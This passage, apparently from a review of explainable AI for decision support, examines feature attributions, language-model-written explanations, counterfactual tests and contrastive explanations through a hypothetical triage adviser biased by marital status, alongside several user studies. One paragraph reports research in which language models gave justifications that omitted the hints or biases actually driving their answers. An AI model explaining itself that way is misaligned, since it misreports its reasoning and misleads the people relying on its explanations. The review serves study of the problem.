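| With adviser and bias chart | 32 | 11 points | 11 points | about 14 points |

The measured gaps are no larger than chance alone would produce, and they shrink at about the same rate. Daish and colleagues report that they found no significant effect of the different numbers of decisions in a simulation they ran beforehand. Even so, the experiment gives little reason to think that the chart made anyone fairer.

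It also couldn't show whether such a chart helps people correct a biased adviser, because the adviser wasn't biased. Its recommendations were right and wrong equally often for every group, and the bias charts came from a random number generator. Participants identified the amount of bias shown in the chart 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, and they rated the system as harder to use with the chart than without it.

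The loan experiment is better evidence for telling people about bias, because its adviser did favour men and the disclosure was true. The disclosure improved decisions only for people who had already seen attributions based on a proxy.

### Written explanations from language models

Many systems now use a language model to turn attributions into a few paragraphs. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admissions. The prompts contained the SHAP values of the three most important features and the person's profile, which included protected attributes such as sex, age or race.

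On average, each explanation mentioned only 1.1% to 6.8% of the protected attributes, depending on the language model. Outside the student data, 45 of the 46 mentions were assurances that the attribute had played no role. It was correct to leave the attributes out of the explanations, because the researchers had trained the scoring models without them and stated this in the prompts. The figures are therefore not evidence that language models cover up bias.

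Some texts contained the opposite error and described an influence that didn't exist. GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28% of its explanations for students in poor health and in 2% for the others. In nearly half of these mentions, health was described as affecting the outcome. A teacher who read such a text would wrongly think she had found health discrimination.

The language models' explanations also differed by group. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assured 38% of non-white law school applicants that race or gender had played no role, compared with 12% of white applicants. When Van den Bulck and colleagues changed the non-white applicants' race to white and nothing else in their profiles, the figure fell to 10%. The assurances also took up space in explanations limited to 250 words. Non-white applicants' explanations covered 15% of the less important features when the prompt included their race and 28%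 when it did not.

Hiding the protected attributes mostly removed that kind of difference, but it did not help with factual errors that depended on other features. In the data on promotions, one to five years of work experience counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, apparently on the assumption that more experience is better. Women had this amount of experience more often than men, so GPT-4o mini correctly described the direction of the most important feature for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 presented only 3% of favourable features as unfavourable, whereas the two smallest models did so with more than half.

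Hidden influences are a more serious problem when a language model both gives the advice and explains it, because there is no separate attribution to compare with the explanation. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such explanations can leave out what changed the answer. When the correct option in every example question was "A", language models became more likely to choose "A" for the next question, but they justified the choice with other reasons. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic inserted hints about the answer into questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and rates for newer ones may differ.

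Wang and colleagues also found that, on hate speech, the reasons language models wrote were less reliable than attributions for detecting bias. In the triage example, a language model could write that patient A needs intensive care because severe symptoms require close monitoring. The nurse would find nothing wrong with that sentence, although it does not mention the marriage.

### Changing the attribute and running the adviser again

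The nurse's software can check directly whether patient A's being married changed the advice, by rerunning the adviser with "unmarried" in the file. The adviser then recommends the ward, with 51% confidence.

The test also shows which decisions need correcting. In the table below, patient C is married and has both severe symptoms and low oxygen. Patient D has severe symptoms and normal oxygen, like patient A, but is unmarried.

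| Patient | Attribution for marital status | Actual advice | Advice with marital status reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (married) | +0.50 | Intensive care, 66% | Ward, 51% |
| B (unmarried) | −0.50 | Intensive care, 59% | Intensive care, 80% |
| C (married) | +0.50 | Intensive care, 80% | Intensive care, 59% |
| D (unmarried) | −0.50 | Ward, 51% | Intensive care, 66% |

Marital status has an attribution of half a point for every patient, but it decided the advice only for patients A and D. A nurse who overruled the adviser whenever she saw marital status on the list would change the decisions for B and C for no reason. Patient D is easy to overlook, because a recommendation for the ward looks ordinary unless someone asks what the advice would have been for a married patient.

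*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) found the same weakness in real data. Barach, an independent researcher, trained a model to decide which people in a census dataset should advance, as if they were job applicants. He then calculated protected attributes' share of the total attribution, including sex and race, and checked whether this share identified the decisions that would change if those attributes were different.

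The share did worse than guessing at identifying which decisions would change. When one decision that would change was compared with one that would not, the share was higher for the one that would change only 26.5% of the time, while guessing would be right half the time. This can happen because the share ignores how close a decision is to the threshold. An applicant far below the threshold can have a large share and no chance of being accepted, whereas a small influence is enough to change the result for someone near it.

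Replacing the protected attributes and measuring the change in the applicant's score did much better, at 96.3%. But Barach defined a biased decision as one that this same replacement would reverse, so this is not independent evidence that the test finds discrimination. The test's main advantages are that its result is easy to interpret and that it needs only one extra run of the adviser per decision.

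A test that changes only the protected attribute can still miss a lot. The new triage adviser never sees marital status, so changing that entry has no effect on its advice. The software would also have to change the emergency contact, which can act as a proxy for marital status, and somebody would first have to suspect that the contact mattered. Barach's test covers only the proxies that its user lists. Reversing the decisions that the test flagged brought the groups' acceptance rates closer together but did not make them equal, because qualifications that counted as legitimate were still correlated with the protected attributes.

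Written records cause a similar difficulty. If a doctor's notes mention that patient A's wife drove him to the hospital, a language model can infer that he is married regardless of what is entered on the form. To change his marital status, the software would have to rewrite the notes, and any other change it made to them could also affect the advice.

The reversed advice also comes from the same adviser, with its other faults, so it doesn't establish that the ward is the right place for patient A.

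An adviser can be unfair to a group even without using the protected attribute or a proxy for it. Dimanov and colleagues give an example with one young person and four older people, in which a model ignores age and decides by a single other feature. It accepts both of the older people who deserved the good outcome but rejects the young person, who also deserved it. The acceptance rate among deserving people is therefore 100% for the older group and 0% for the young one, although changing anyone's age would not change the model's decision.

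Something similar could happen in triage if an oxygen sensor missed low oxygen more often in patients with dark skin. The adviser would treat identical readings the same way, so changing a patient's recorded race would not alter its advice, and every attribution would correctly show that race had no influence. To discover the problem, the hospital would have to find out which patients had needed intensive care and, among those patients, compare how often the adviser had recommended it for people with dark skin and people with light skin. A nurse can't make that comparison from one patient's file.

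## What a contrastive explanation says and how the alternative is chosen

The nurse's last question was why the adviser recommends intensive care rather than the ward. A contrastive explanation gives only the reasons that distinguish the advised option (the fact) from the option she compares it with (the foil). Explainable AI researchers took both terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who studied "why" questions that contain a stated or implied "rather than".

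### Why this rather than that

Someone once asked the American bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he supposedly replied, "Because that's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the person asking presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel used the story in 1981 to argue that every explanation depends on a set of alternatives.

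Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine happened this year rather than in other years. It doesn't explain why the famine happened in India rather than in another country with the same drought, but the Indian government's failure to store food might.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) brought this work to the attention of AI researchers. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and concluded that people ask why one event happened instead of another. They usually ask because something surprised them, so the foil is what they had expected. A foil also makes the question easier to answer. A full explanation of why a program labelled a picture "beetle" would have to cover everything that makes an animal a beetle, but an explanation of why it didn't choose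 "spider" only has to mention that the animal has six legs.

### Lipton's condition and Miller's model

According to Lipton, an answer to a contrastive question must cite something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the case of the foil. The philosopher David Lewis said he went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash had invited him. Lipton points out that this explains the choice only if Oxford had not also invited him.

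Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, turned this condition into a formal definition for AI systems. He describes a system as a set of variables and the functions that connect them. A contrastive cause is a pair of values for the same variables, one actual and one hypothetical, that meets five conditions:

- The actual values are at least part of a cause of the fact.
- The foil did not happen.
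- The hypothetical values would be at least part of a cause of the foil in some situation that the system allows.
- No variable has the same value in both halves of the pair.
- The pair covers as many variables as the other conditions permit.

In Miller's example, a program labels a picture "bee" rather than "fly" because the animal has four wings and a stinger, whereas a fly has two wings and no stinger. The program also needs to find six legs before it answers "bee", but the explanation leaves the legs out because flies have six too.

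In this sense, the advice for Patient A has two contrastive causes: having severe symptoms rather than not having them, and being married rather than unmarried. If either were different, the advice would be the ward instead.

Miller also requires an explanation to give people a fact about the case that they didn't already know. This is too strict for the nurse, who can read in the file that patient A is married but doesn't know that the adviser uses this fact.

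Miller's model also covers questions that compare two real cases. The nurse might ask why the adviser recommends intensive care for patient A but the ward for patient D, who also has severe symptoms and normal oxygen. The only difference between them is that A is married, so the answer exposes the bias immediately. In 2021, Miller knew of no explainable AI research on such questions, although clinicians in one study had asked to see similar past patients, whether or not they had the same diagnosis. The comparison works best if the records contain a nearly identical patient.

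*Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) found that Miller's definition inherits problems from the older theory of causal explanation it builds on, and proposed two improved versions. All three versions share a simpler form, in which a contrastive explanation combines ordinary explanations of the fact and the foil and keeps only the values that differ.

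### Is every explanation contrastive?

Miller's survey states that people request only contrastive explanations. Lipton makes the weaker claim that "many" why-questions are contrastive. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber reject the idea that every question has an unstated foil. They argue that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity about how it fits into the world.

Other critics accept contrastive questions but deny that they are special. In 1988, Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", so a complete answer would explain both why P happened and why Q didn't. Lipton replied that his preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide* one evening, but not why he went out at all. So we can explain why P happened rather than Q without fully explaining why P happened.

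In *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, Gijsbers (2018) considers the remaining dispute merely verbal. A full explanation would list everything that made a difference to an event, and a contrastive explanation is the part of that list concerning one alternative. Nobody can give the full list in practice, because it would include the event's entire causal history.

Decision support doesn't depend on the outcome of this debate. The nurse has a foil because she intends to choose the ward, even if not everyone who asks "why" has one. But if a contrastive explanation is only part of the full explanation, the choice of foil determines which parts are left out.

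### Subtracting one option's score from the other's

The triage adviser adds up points, so its contrastive explanations are easy to calculate. The software subtracts the foil's points from the advised option's points, one feature at a time:

lead over the foil = (advised option's starting value − foil's starting value) + sum over the patient's features of (points for the advised option − points for the foil)

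| Intensive care minus ward | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | −1.2 − 0.5 = −1.7 | −1.2 − 0.5 = −1.7 |
| Severe symptoms | 2.0 − 0.5 = +1.5 | 2.0 − 0.5 = +1.5 |
| Low oxygen | does not apply | 1.0 − 0.4 = +0.6 |
| Married | 1.0 − 0 = +1.0 | does not apply |
| Lead of intensive care | +0.8 | +0.4 |

The ward starts 1.7 points ahead of intensive care. Severe symptoms make up only 1.5 of those points, which leaves intensive care 0.2 points behind for both patients. Low oxygen then puts it ahead for patient B, and being married does so for patient A.

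The feature attribution for patient A made marriage (+0.50) look less important than severe symptoms (+1.20), partly because it left out the points that severe symptoms also give the ward. When one option's score is subtracted from the other's, a feature decides between them if its contribution to the difference is larger than the lead. Marriage therefore decides the advice for patient A but not for patient C, who also has low oxygen and for whom intensive care leads by 1.4 points.

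This test works only if each contribution is measured relative to the feature being absent. If developers subtracted Shapley values based on the average patient, marriage would get +0.50 for patient A. That is less than the lead of 0.8, so the nurse could wrongly conclude that marriage had made no difference. The safest display shows the lead with and without each feature.

### Counterfactual explanations

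A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would change the advice, such as "if patient A were unmarried, the adviser would recommend the ward". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions, who may want to understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time. Developers can produce them without understanding the model's internal workings, by having software search for the case most similar to the real one that gets a different output.

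Bjøru and colleagues note that researchers in explainable AI use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" for the same type of explanation, while "counterfactual" has another meaning in the study of causes. It is still useful to separate the terms, because a counterfactual explanation changes the case, whereas a contrastive explanation compares two outcomes for the case as it is. Miller complained in 2021 that most research on "why not?" questions offered only counterfactuals and did not spell out the difference between fact and foil.

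The distinction matters when there are more than two options. Suppose the nurse asks why patient A shouldn't go home. The counterfactual about marriage doesn't answer her, because it leads to the ward. No change to the three features would make the adviser send anyone home, because the ward starts half a point ahead of home and severe symptoms and low oxygen only widen the gap. The software can still subtract the two scores, but Miller argues that if a foil is impossible, the explanation should say so. Here, that would tell the nurse that her adviser never recommends sending a patient home, which she would want to know.

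If intensive care and the ward were the only options, any change that ended the recommendation of intensive care would lead to the ward. The questions "what would change the advice?" and "why not the ward?" would then have nearly the same answer, but patient C's case shows a difference. The only single change that would send C to the ward is the absence of severe symptoms, so the shortest counterfactual leaves out marriage, while the subtraction includes it because it adds a full point to the lead.

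Counterfactuals also don't show why the advised option is supposed to be right. *Persuasive Contrastive Explanations* therefore proposes adding evidence that is sufficient for the advised outcome. For patient A, that evidence would be having severe symptoms and being married, which together lead to intensive care whatever the oxygen reading. The nurse would see at once that being married is not an acceptable reason.

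*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested counterfactuals with 236 people who estimated house prices with the help of an AI model. One group saw a single alternative value for features such as floor area, and another saw a range of values. A third group saw feature importance scores, and a fourth saw no explanation. Only the group that saw ranges estimated prices significantly better than the group that saw no explanation.

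The researchers conclude that ranges are better, but their evidence is weak. The estimated benefit of single values was about three-quarters that of ranges, and the differences between the types of explanation were not statistically significant. People who saw ranges also handed more decisions to the AI. None of the explanations made people significantly better at predicting the AI's answer for a new house.

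### Foil trees

Most modern models have no table of points to subtract, so researchers need other ways to find the difference between two options. Van der Waa and other colleagues proposed one in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (2018). A decision tree sorts cases by asking a series of questions, and each path ends in a leaf that gives the answer. The method has four steps:

1. Train a decision tree to recognise the cases in which the model would choose the foil.
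2. Find the leaf that contains the present case, called the fact-leaf.
3. Find the closest leaf whose answer is the foil, called the foil-leaf.
4. Take the rules that lead to the foil-leaf but not to the fact-leaf, merge any that overlap, and turn them into an explanation.

For the triage adviser with the ward as the foil, the tree could first test whether symptoms are severe. If they aren't, the answer is "ward". If they are, the tree tests oxygen, and low oxygen leads to "not ward". For patients with normal oxygen, the last test is marital status, where "married" leads to "not ward" and "unmarried" to "ward". Patient A is in the "married" leaf, next to a "ward" leaf. The two leaves differ only in marital status, so the nurse learns that A would have gone to the ward if unmarried.

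On three standard classification tasks, the method produced explanations that were shorter than a full list of features and closely matched the underlying model. But two equally accurate trees can give different explanations. If the triage tree checked marital status before oxygen, patient A would be three steps from each of two "ward" leaves, one for unmarried patients with normal oxygen and one for everyone without severe symptoms. If the software picked the second leaf, its explanation would cite only the severe symptoms, and the nurse would not learn that the tree also uses marital status.

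### Pertinent negatives

Sometimes the reason for a decision is something that is missing. A handwritten 4 with an open top is a 4 partly because it lacks the stroke that would turn it into a 9. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, call such an absence a pertinent negative. Their method looks for two things:

- The pertinent positive is the smallest part of the case that is enough, when present, to produce the model's output.
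- The pertinent negative is the smallest thing that must stay absent, because adding it would change the output.

They applied the method to handwritten digits, procurement fraud and brain activity.

For patient A, the pertinent positive is having severe symptoms and being married. A has no pertinent negative, because the only missing feature is low oxygen, and adding it would leave the advice at intensive care. For patient D, whom the adviser sends to the ward, marriage and low oxygen are each a pertinent negative, because adding either would change the advice to intensive care. A nurse who learns that D goes to the ward because D isn't married can see that the bias harms unmarried patients. But low oxygen is an equally small addition, so software that reports only one pertinent negative might report low oxygen and hide the bias.

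### Ways of choosing the foil

Someone has to choose the foil before software can calculate a difference. If the nurse types only "why intensive care?", the most literal reading is "why intensive care rather than anything else?". Miller, following Lipton, warns that answering this would mean giving all the causes, which a contrast is meant to avoid.

Software can use the runner-up, the option with the second-highest score, as the alternative without asking the person for anything. For patients A and B, the runner-up is the ward, which happens to be the nurse's choice. But the runner-up may not always be the alternative people have in mind. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, criticise such alternatives for reflecting the model's view of the task instead of the person's.

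The alternative can also be a fixed standard, such as the treatment that a guideline recommends. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians wanted AI systems to compare their suggestions with existing standards of care. Lipton's example of a car that belches black smoke shows why a standard is useful. Many causes of the smoke also make the engine run, so removing one might only stop the car. Asking why the car smokes rather than running normally picks out the fault. But a guideline that agrees with the adviser provides no foil, even if the nurse disagrees with both.

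The decision-maker can also name the foil, so nobody has to guess it and the explanation addresses the actual disagreement. But people must then make an initial decision before they get AI support, and they tend to dislike receiving it afterwards.

To avoid that step, Buçinca and colleagues predict what the person would choose. In their system, one model makes the recommendation and another predicts an average person's answer, which becomes the foil. A third component finds how the two answers differ, and a language model turns the differences into a readable explanation. They compared predicted foils with stated ones in an experiment on decision-making skills. A prediction for the average person can still be wrong for a particular person, such as a nurse with 20 years' experience.

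People infer unstated foils from context. Besch and Gerstenberg, in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, gave 200 participants 15 short stories. In one, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. The question could mean why Sally opened it rather than Frank, why she didn't leave it closed, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. Some participants chose the meaning they thought the asker intended. Others judged what would happen next, which alternative was most similar to the real event, or what could have happened instead.

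Answers about what could have happened instead correlated most strongly with the chosen meaning, at 0.82, compared with 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for what people had expected beforehand. Learning what Sally did seems to change which alternatives people consider.

Language models were less reliable. GPT-5.2 agreed with the most common human choice in ten of the 15 stories and Llama 3.1 70B in 12, while two much smaller models did so in six and five. The models' choices also did not consistently follow from their own judgments about what could have happened. Newer models may do better, but stating the foil in conversations with chatbots, as Besch and Gerstenberg advise, takes only a few words. If a nurse has already entered her decision, the software should use it as the foil, because a guess might be wrong.

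### What happens with the wrong foil

A true explanation can still answer the wrong question. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) illustrates this with the sentence "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty." This is a good answer if the foil is not drinking anything, but a bad one if the foil is drinking tea, because thirst is a reason to drink either.

In triage, the wrong foil can hide a bias. For example, the software might compare intensive care with sending patient A home when the nurse intends to choose the ward.

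| Patient A | Intensive care minus ward | Intensive care minus home |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | −1.7 | −1.2 |
| Severe symptoms | +1.5 | +3.0 |
| Married | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Lead of intensive care | +0.8 | +2.8 |
| Lead if the patient were unmarried | −0.2 | +1.8 |

Both columns describe the adviser correctly, but severe symptoms are enough to rank intensive care above home, so a short explanation of that comparison would mention only the symptoms. The nurse would read that patient A is too ill to go home, which she already knew, and might take it as a reason to give up her plan for the ward. The explanation would leave out marriage for every patient the adviser recommends for intensive care, because marriage never determines whether it prefers intensive care to home. A vendor who always used home as the foil could therefore give the hospital accurate explanations without ever revealing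 that marriage had led the adviser to recommend intensive care for anyone.

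## Contrastive explanations when a person departs from the advice

The nurse intends to send both patients to the ward, although the adviser recommends intensive care for both. The software can use her decision as the foil in its explanation. She also has a reason to read that explanation, because she and the adviser can't both be right.

Buçinca and colleagues give the example of a clinician who has medication B in mind when an adviser suggests medication A. An ordinary explanation would list the advantages of A, but the clinician would still wonder what was wrong with B. In a contrastive explanation, the adviser could acknowledge that B suits most patients because the treatment is short, then point out that A is less likely to interact with the drugs this patient already takes. The clinician may know both medications well but have missed something on the patient's drug list.

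### When to reconsider and when to hold firm

For patient B, the contrastive explanation gives low oxygen as the reason for choosing intensive care over the ward. If the nurse overlooked that reading, she has good reason to reconsider. For patient A, the explanation gives the marriage as the reason, which the hospital's guidelines exclude from the decision, so she has good reason to keep her original choice.

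Both outcomes depend on the fact being real, and a faulty sensor could have produced the low oxygen reading. The adviser's use of the fact must also be sound, as it is for low oxygen but not for marriage. The nurse must also be able to tell a sound reason from a merely persuasive one, which is easy if the screen reads "married: +1.0" but much harder if a language model turns the same entry into a sentence about how close family support helps patients recover from intensive care.

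An adviser can also always give a reason against the person's choice, because it recommends the option with the highest score and something in its calculation must favour that option. The nurse would get an argument against the ward whether or not the ward was the right choice, so she has to judge the argument by its content.

### How often departures are mistakes

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Participants saw photographs and specifications of each car and the opinion of an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time. They departed from the advice in 30.5% of all decisions. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so about two-thirds of the departures were mistakes.

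Participants did somewhat better than if they had departed from the advice at random, rejecting about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. But there was three times as much correct advice as wrong advice, so most departures were mistakes. If the two rates stayed the same, most departures would be right once the adviser's accuracy fell below about 58%.

In the experiment, participants made the right decision 64% of the time. If an explanation had led them to always follow the advice, this would have risen to 75%, the adviser's own accuracy. It would have risen to about 85% if they had departed from the advice only when it was wrong, but to do that, people need to recognise which reasons are sound.

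Mishra and colleagues didn't test contrastive explanations, and they showed the advice together with the car, so they couldn't tell who had changed their mind. But they gave some participants ordinary written explanations, which made people more willing to follow the adviser without measurably helping them find its errors. Those participants followed 75% of the correct advice, compared with 70% for the others, and rejected 38% of the wrong advice, compared with 40% for the others. The second difference was not statistically significant.

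Some participants also saw two assessments from the same AI model, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. When the two agreed, participants who saw both rejected only 25% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for those who didn't. When the two disagreed, seeing them made no difference. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed.

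Doctors may make the same mistake. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of dermatology questions, concludes that displaying a source can replace scrutiny instead of encouraging it. A named fact in a contrastive explanation could have the same effect if the nurse takes its presence as proof that the adviser checked the case carefully.

### Changing one's mind after a disagreement

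In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) recorded what people thought before they saw the advice. Their 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a decision, saw the adviser's suggestion and decided again. The adviser was right about 11 of the students.

When the adviser disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what they would have achieved by always following the adviser.

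Disagreement made people pay more attention. They took about twice as long over their second decision when the adviser disagreed with them as when it agreed. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation to test attention. Everyone who saw that explanation already agreed with the adviser about the student, and 87% of them missed the instruction. These results are a good argument for explaining advice when a person departs from it, since people may barely read an explanation of advice they already agree with.

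But attention did not reliably help people judge the advice. Among participants with no AI experience who received written explanations, 77% switched when the adviser was right and 73% when it was wrong. The figures for people with AI experience were 51% and 37%. Spillner and colleagues compared these subgroups only descriptively, so the exact differences are uncertain.

This experiment used feature attributions, but they gave participants much the same information as contrastive explanations would have. With only two possible outcomes, a fact that counts towards dropping out also counts against graduating.

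### Deciding before seeing the advice

Software that uses a person's own choice as the foil has to ask for that choice first, and many designs ask before showing any advice. Zana Buçinca and two colleagues found in 2021 that asking first reduces overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately.

But deciding first can make people too reluctant to change their minds. Spillner and colleagues found that participants were less likely to switch the longer they had spent on their first decision. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who decided first used AI advice less, even when it was more accurate than they were. A contrastive explanation might correct this by showing radiologists what they had missed.

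The order can also affect the adviser if it is a language model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) reports that what clinicians tell an AI system can push it toward either kind of recommendation. If such an adviser read "ward" before it answered, it might just agree with the triage nurse. The software should therefore settle the recommendation first and use her choice only to select the comparison.

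### A contrast with the person's own choice

Buçinca and colleagues tested this kind of explanation in 2025 with 628 people. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters, based on their fitness, goals and preferences. Natalie, for example, is 62, does little exercise, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the adviser recommends pilates.

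Each participant completed five cases alone, 14 with whatever support their group received, and then another five alone. The researchers simulated the adviser so that it was right in ten of the 14 supported cases (71.4%). In earlier tests, people without help had been right about 30% of the time. The five groups differed in their support:

- One group had no adviser.
- One received the advice with an ordinary explanation, which gave only the reasons for the recommended exercise.
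- One received the advice with a contrastive explanation whose foil was a predicted human choice, labelled as what many people would choose.
- One received the same kind of explanation with a randomly selected foil.
- One decided first and then received the advice with an explanation that used their own choice as the foil. If they had already chosen the recommended exercise, they received an ordinary explanation.

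The table shows how often participants' answers matched wrong advice, and how often they were right in the last five cases, when they worked alone again. The figures are adjusted for how well participants did in the first five cases.

| Support | Answers matching wrong advice | Later accuracy without support |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a random foil | 54% | 41% |
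| Contrast with the person's own choice | 59% | 43% |
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 58% | 47% |

Deciding first and then reading a contrastive explanation did not protect people from wrong advice. Overreliance was nearly the same as with ordinary explanations (59% and 58%), and so was accuracy in the supported cases (57% and 58%, compared with 31% for people without an adviser). When the advice was wrong, participants with an adviser were right only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for those without one.

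The benefit appeared afterwards, when people worked alone. Those who had seen predicted foils did significantly better than those who had seen ordinary explanations. The 43% for people whose own choice had been the foil was not significantly different from either group's result, but was significantly better than the 32% for people who had no adviser. The comparison with the no-adviser group may slightly overstate the benefit of having an adviser, because the researchers excluded people with very low accuracy only from the groups that had one.

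This learning could prevent mistaken departures later. After several disagreements about low oxygen, the nurse might start checking the reading before she decides. But she could also learn the adviser's errors, and begin to see married patients as better candidates for intensive care. Buçinca and colleagues recognise that explanations that teach well could also spread misinformation, and they recommend showing explanations only when the adviser is confident. In the triage example, with a confidence threshold of 60%, the nurse would see an explanation for patient A (66%) but not for patient B (59%), so she wouldn't find out about the low oxygen she had overlooked.

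People also disliked having their own choices corrected. Participants in that group felt less competent and less connected to the AI than those in the other three groups with an adviser. They also felt less autonomous than people who saw a predicted or random foil before deciding, but not less autonomous than people who received ordinary explanations. How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned, so these feelings don't show that the explanations taught them less. The feelings could still matter in a hospital if nurses stopped using a system that criticised their decisions.

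### Why the contrast may have cancelled the benefit

Earlier studies found less overreliance when people decided first and then saw an ordinary explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that their contrastive explanations were more persuasive because they addressed each participant's decision and gave evidence that it was worse than the adviser's. This added persuasiveness may have undone the benefit of deciding first. The suggestion is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because no group decided first and then received only ordinary explanations.

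The researchers designed the explanations to give true reasons even when the advice was wrong, and a manual check found only occasional errors about whether a character preferred to exercise indoors or outdoors. True reasons can support a bad recommendation if they are not the ones that matter most. For example, Patient A is married, so checking the file would only confirm that reason.

The explanations also mentioned the advantages of the other option. The one for Natalie includes a concession that resistance training may build more muscle, followed by the argument that pilates is better for flexibility. Such brief concessions were evidently not enough to make people resist wrong advice.

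However, the experiment was a poor test of what happens when someone is about to depart from the advice and be right. To make the adviser wrong, the researchers had it recommend the exercise that people were most likely to choose by mistake. Many participants would have chosen that exercise anyway, and those who did so in the group that decided first then received an explanation supporting their choice. The 59% includes these people as well as those who gave up a better choice. Since people without an adviser were right in only 29% of these cases, there were few correct choices to give up.

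Whenever the advice was wrong, the predicted foil was wrong too, and usually an even worse choice, so the comparison never pointed participants to the right answer. Buçinca and colleagues think this may be why seeing two options did not reduce overreliance, even though second opinions have reduced it in some other studies. The group that decided first didn't have this problem, because a participant's own choice could be correct.

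### Evidence for and against each option

One response to these problems is to stop defending a recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed evaluative AI, in which the system may rule out unlikely options but doesn't have to recommend one. The decision-maker chooses which options to examine and asks for the evidence for and against each. The system can also use the evidence to compare two options. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that presents evidence for and against several diagnoses for skin cancer images.

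For patient A, such a system would list severe symptoms and marriage as evidence for intensive care, and severe symptoms as weaker evidence for the ward. The nurse would see marriage listed as evidence, as she would in a contrastive explanation, but she would not be defending her choice against a recommendation. She would not know which option the adviser preferred unless she worked it out from the evidence.

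Le and colleagues calculated the strength of the evidence with a measure called the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log(probability of the fact if the option is right ÷ probability of the fact if it is wrong)

Suppose 60% of patients who need intensive care have low oxygen, compared with 20% of those who don't. Low oxygen is then three times as common in the first group, so its weight is log 3, or about 1.1. A positive weight supports the option, a negative one counts against it, and zero means the fact makes no difference.

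In their experiment, 302 people judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. The adviser was right about six of the houses. One group saw the adviser's recommendation and the evidence about that price. A second group saw the same evidence without the recommendation. The third group saw evidence for and against all three prices, also without a recommendation.

| What participants saw | Matched the adviser when it was wrong | Differed from it when it was right |
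|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with evidence | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence for the hidden recommendation | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for and against every price | 53% | 24% |

Seeing evidence about every price greatly reduced agreement with wrong recommendations but somewhat increased disagreement with correct ones. It also led to the best Brier score of the three groups, 0.27, compared with 0.29 for those who saw a recommendation. Simply hiding the recommendation helped much less, because people often couldn't tell what the evidence was supposed to support and ignored it.

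The result depends heavily on the adviser being wrong half the time. If people still agreed with wrong advice and disagreed with correct advice at the same rates, the extra disagreement with correct advice would outweigh the benefit once the adviser was right more than about 76% of the time. Many hospitals would presumably want an adviser at least that accurate.

Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to explain their choices. Those who saw evidence for and against every price used it more often than the other groups did, and some noticed when two prices had similar support. But for one house, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price when the correct answer was high, and everyone who saw it chose medium.

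*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from the approach. The study asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income. One group worked alone, and the others received a recommendation, evidence for and against, or both. Participants in the group that followed Miller's proposal most closely had to click buttons to see the evidence.

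That group had the worst average Brier score, 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people working alone and 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation. The differences were not statistically significant, and four estimates per person are too few for a precise comparison. Only 62.6% of the group opened the evidence in every round, so the rest did not get its full benefit.

The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. Kornowicz's adviser was right for 15 of the 20 people in the test set, or 75%, which is close to the accuracy at which the advantage in the house price experiment would disappear. Participants in that experiment also saw the evidence without having to ask for it.

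Kornowicz also found that people who received help mentioned fewer facts when describing how they had made their estimates. Participants who worked alone mentioned about three on average, while those who had seen a recommendation, evidence or both mentioned two or fewer. Those who received help may have done less of their own thinking, or they may have mentioned fewer facts because they also had the AI's contribution to describe.

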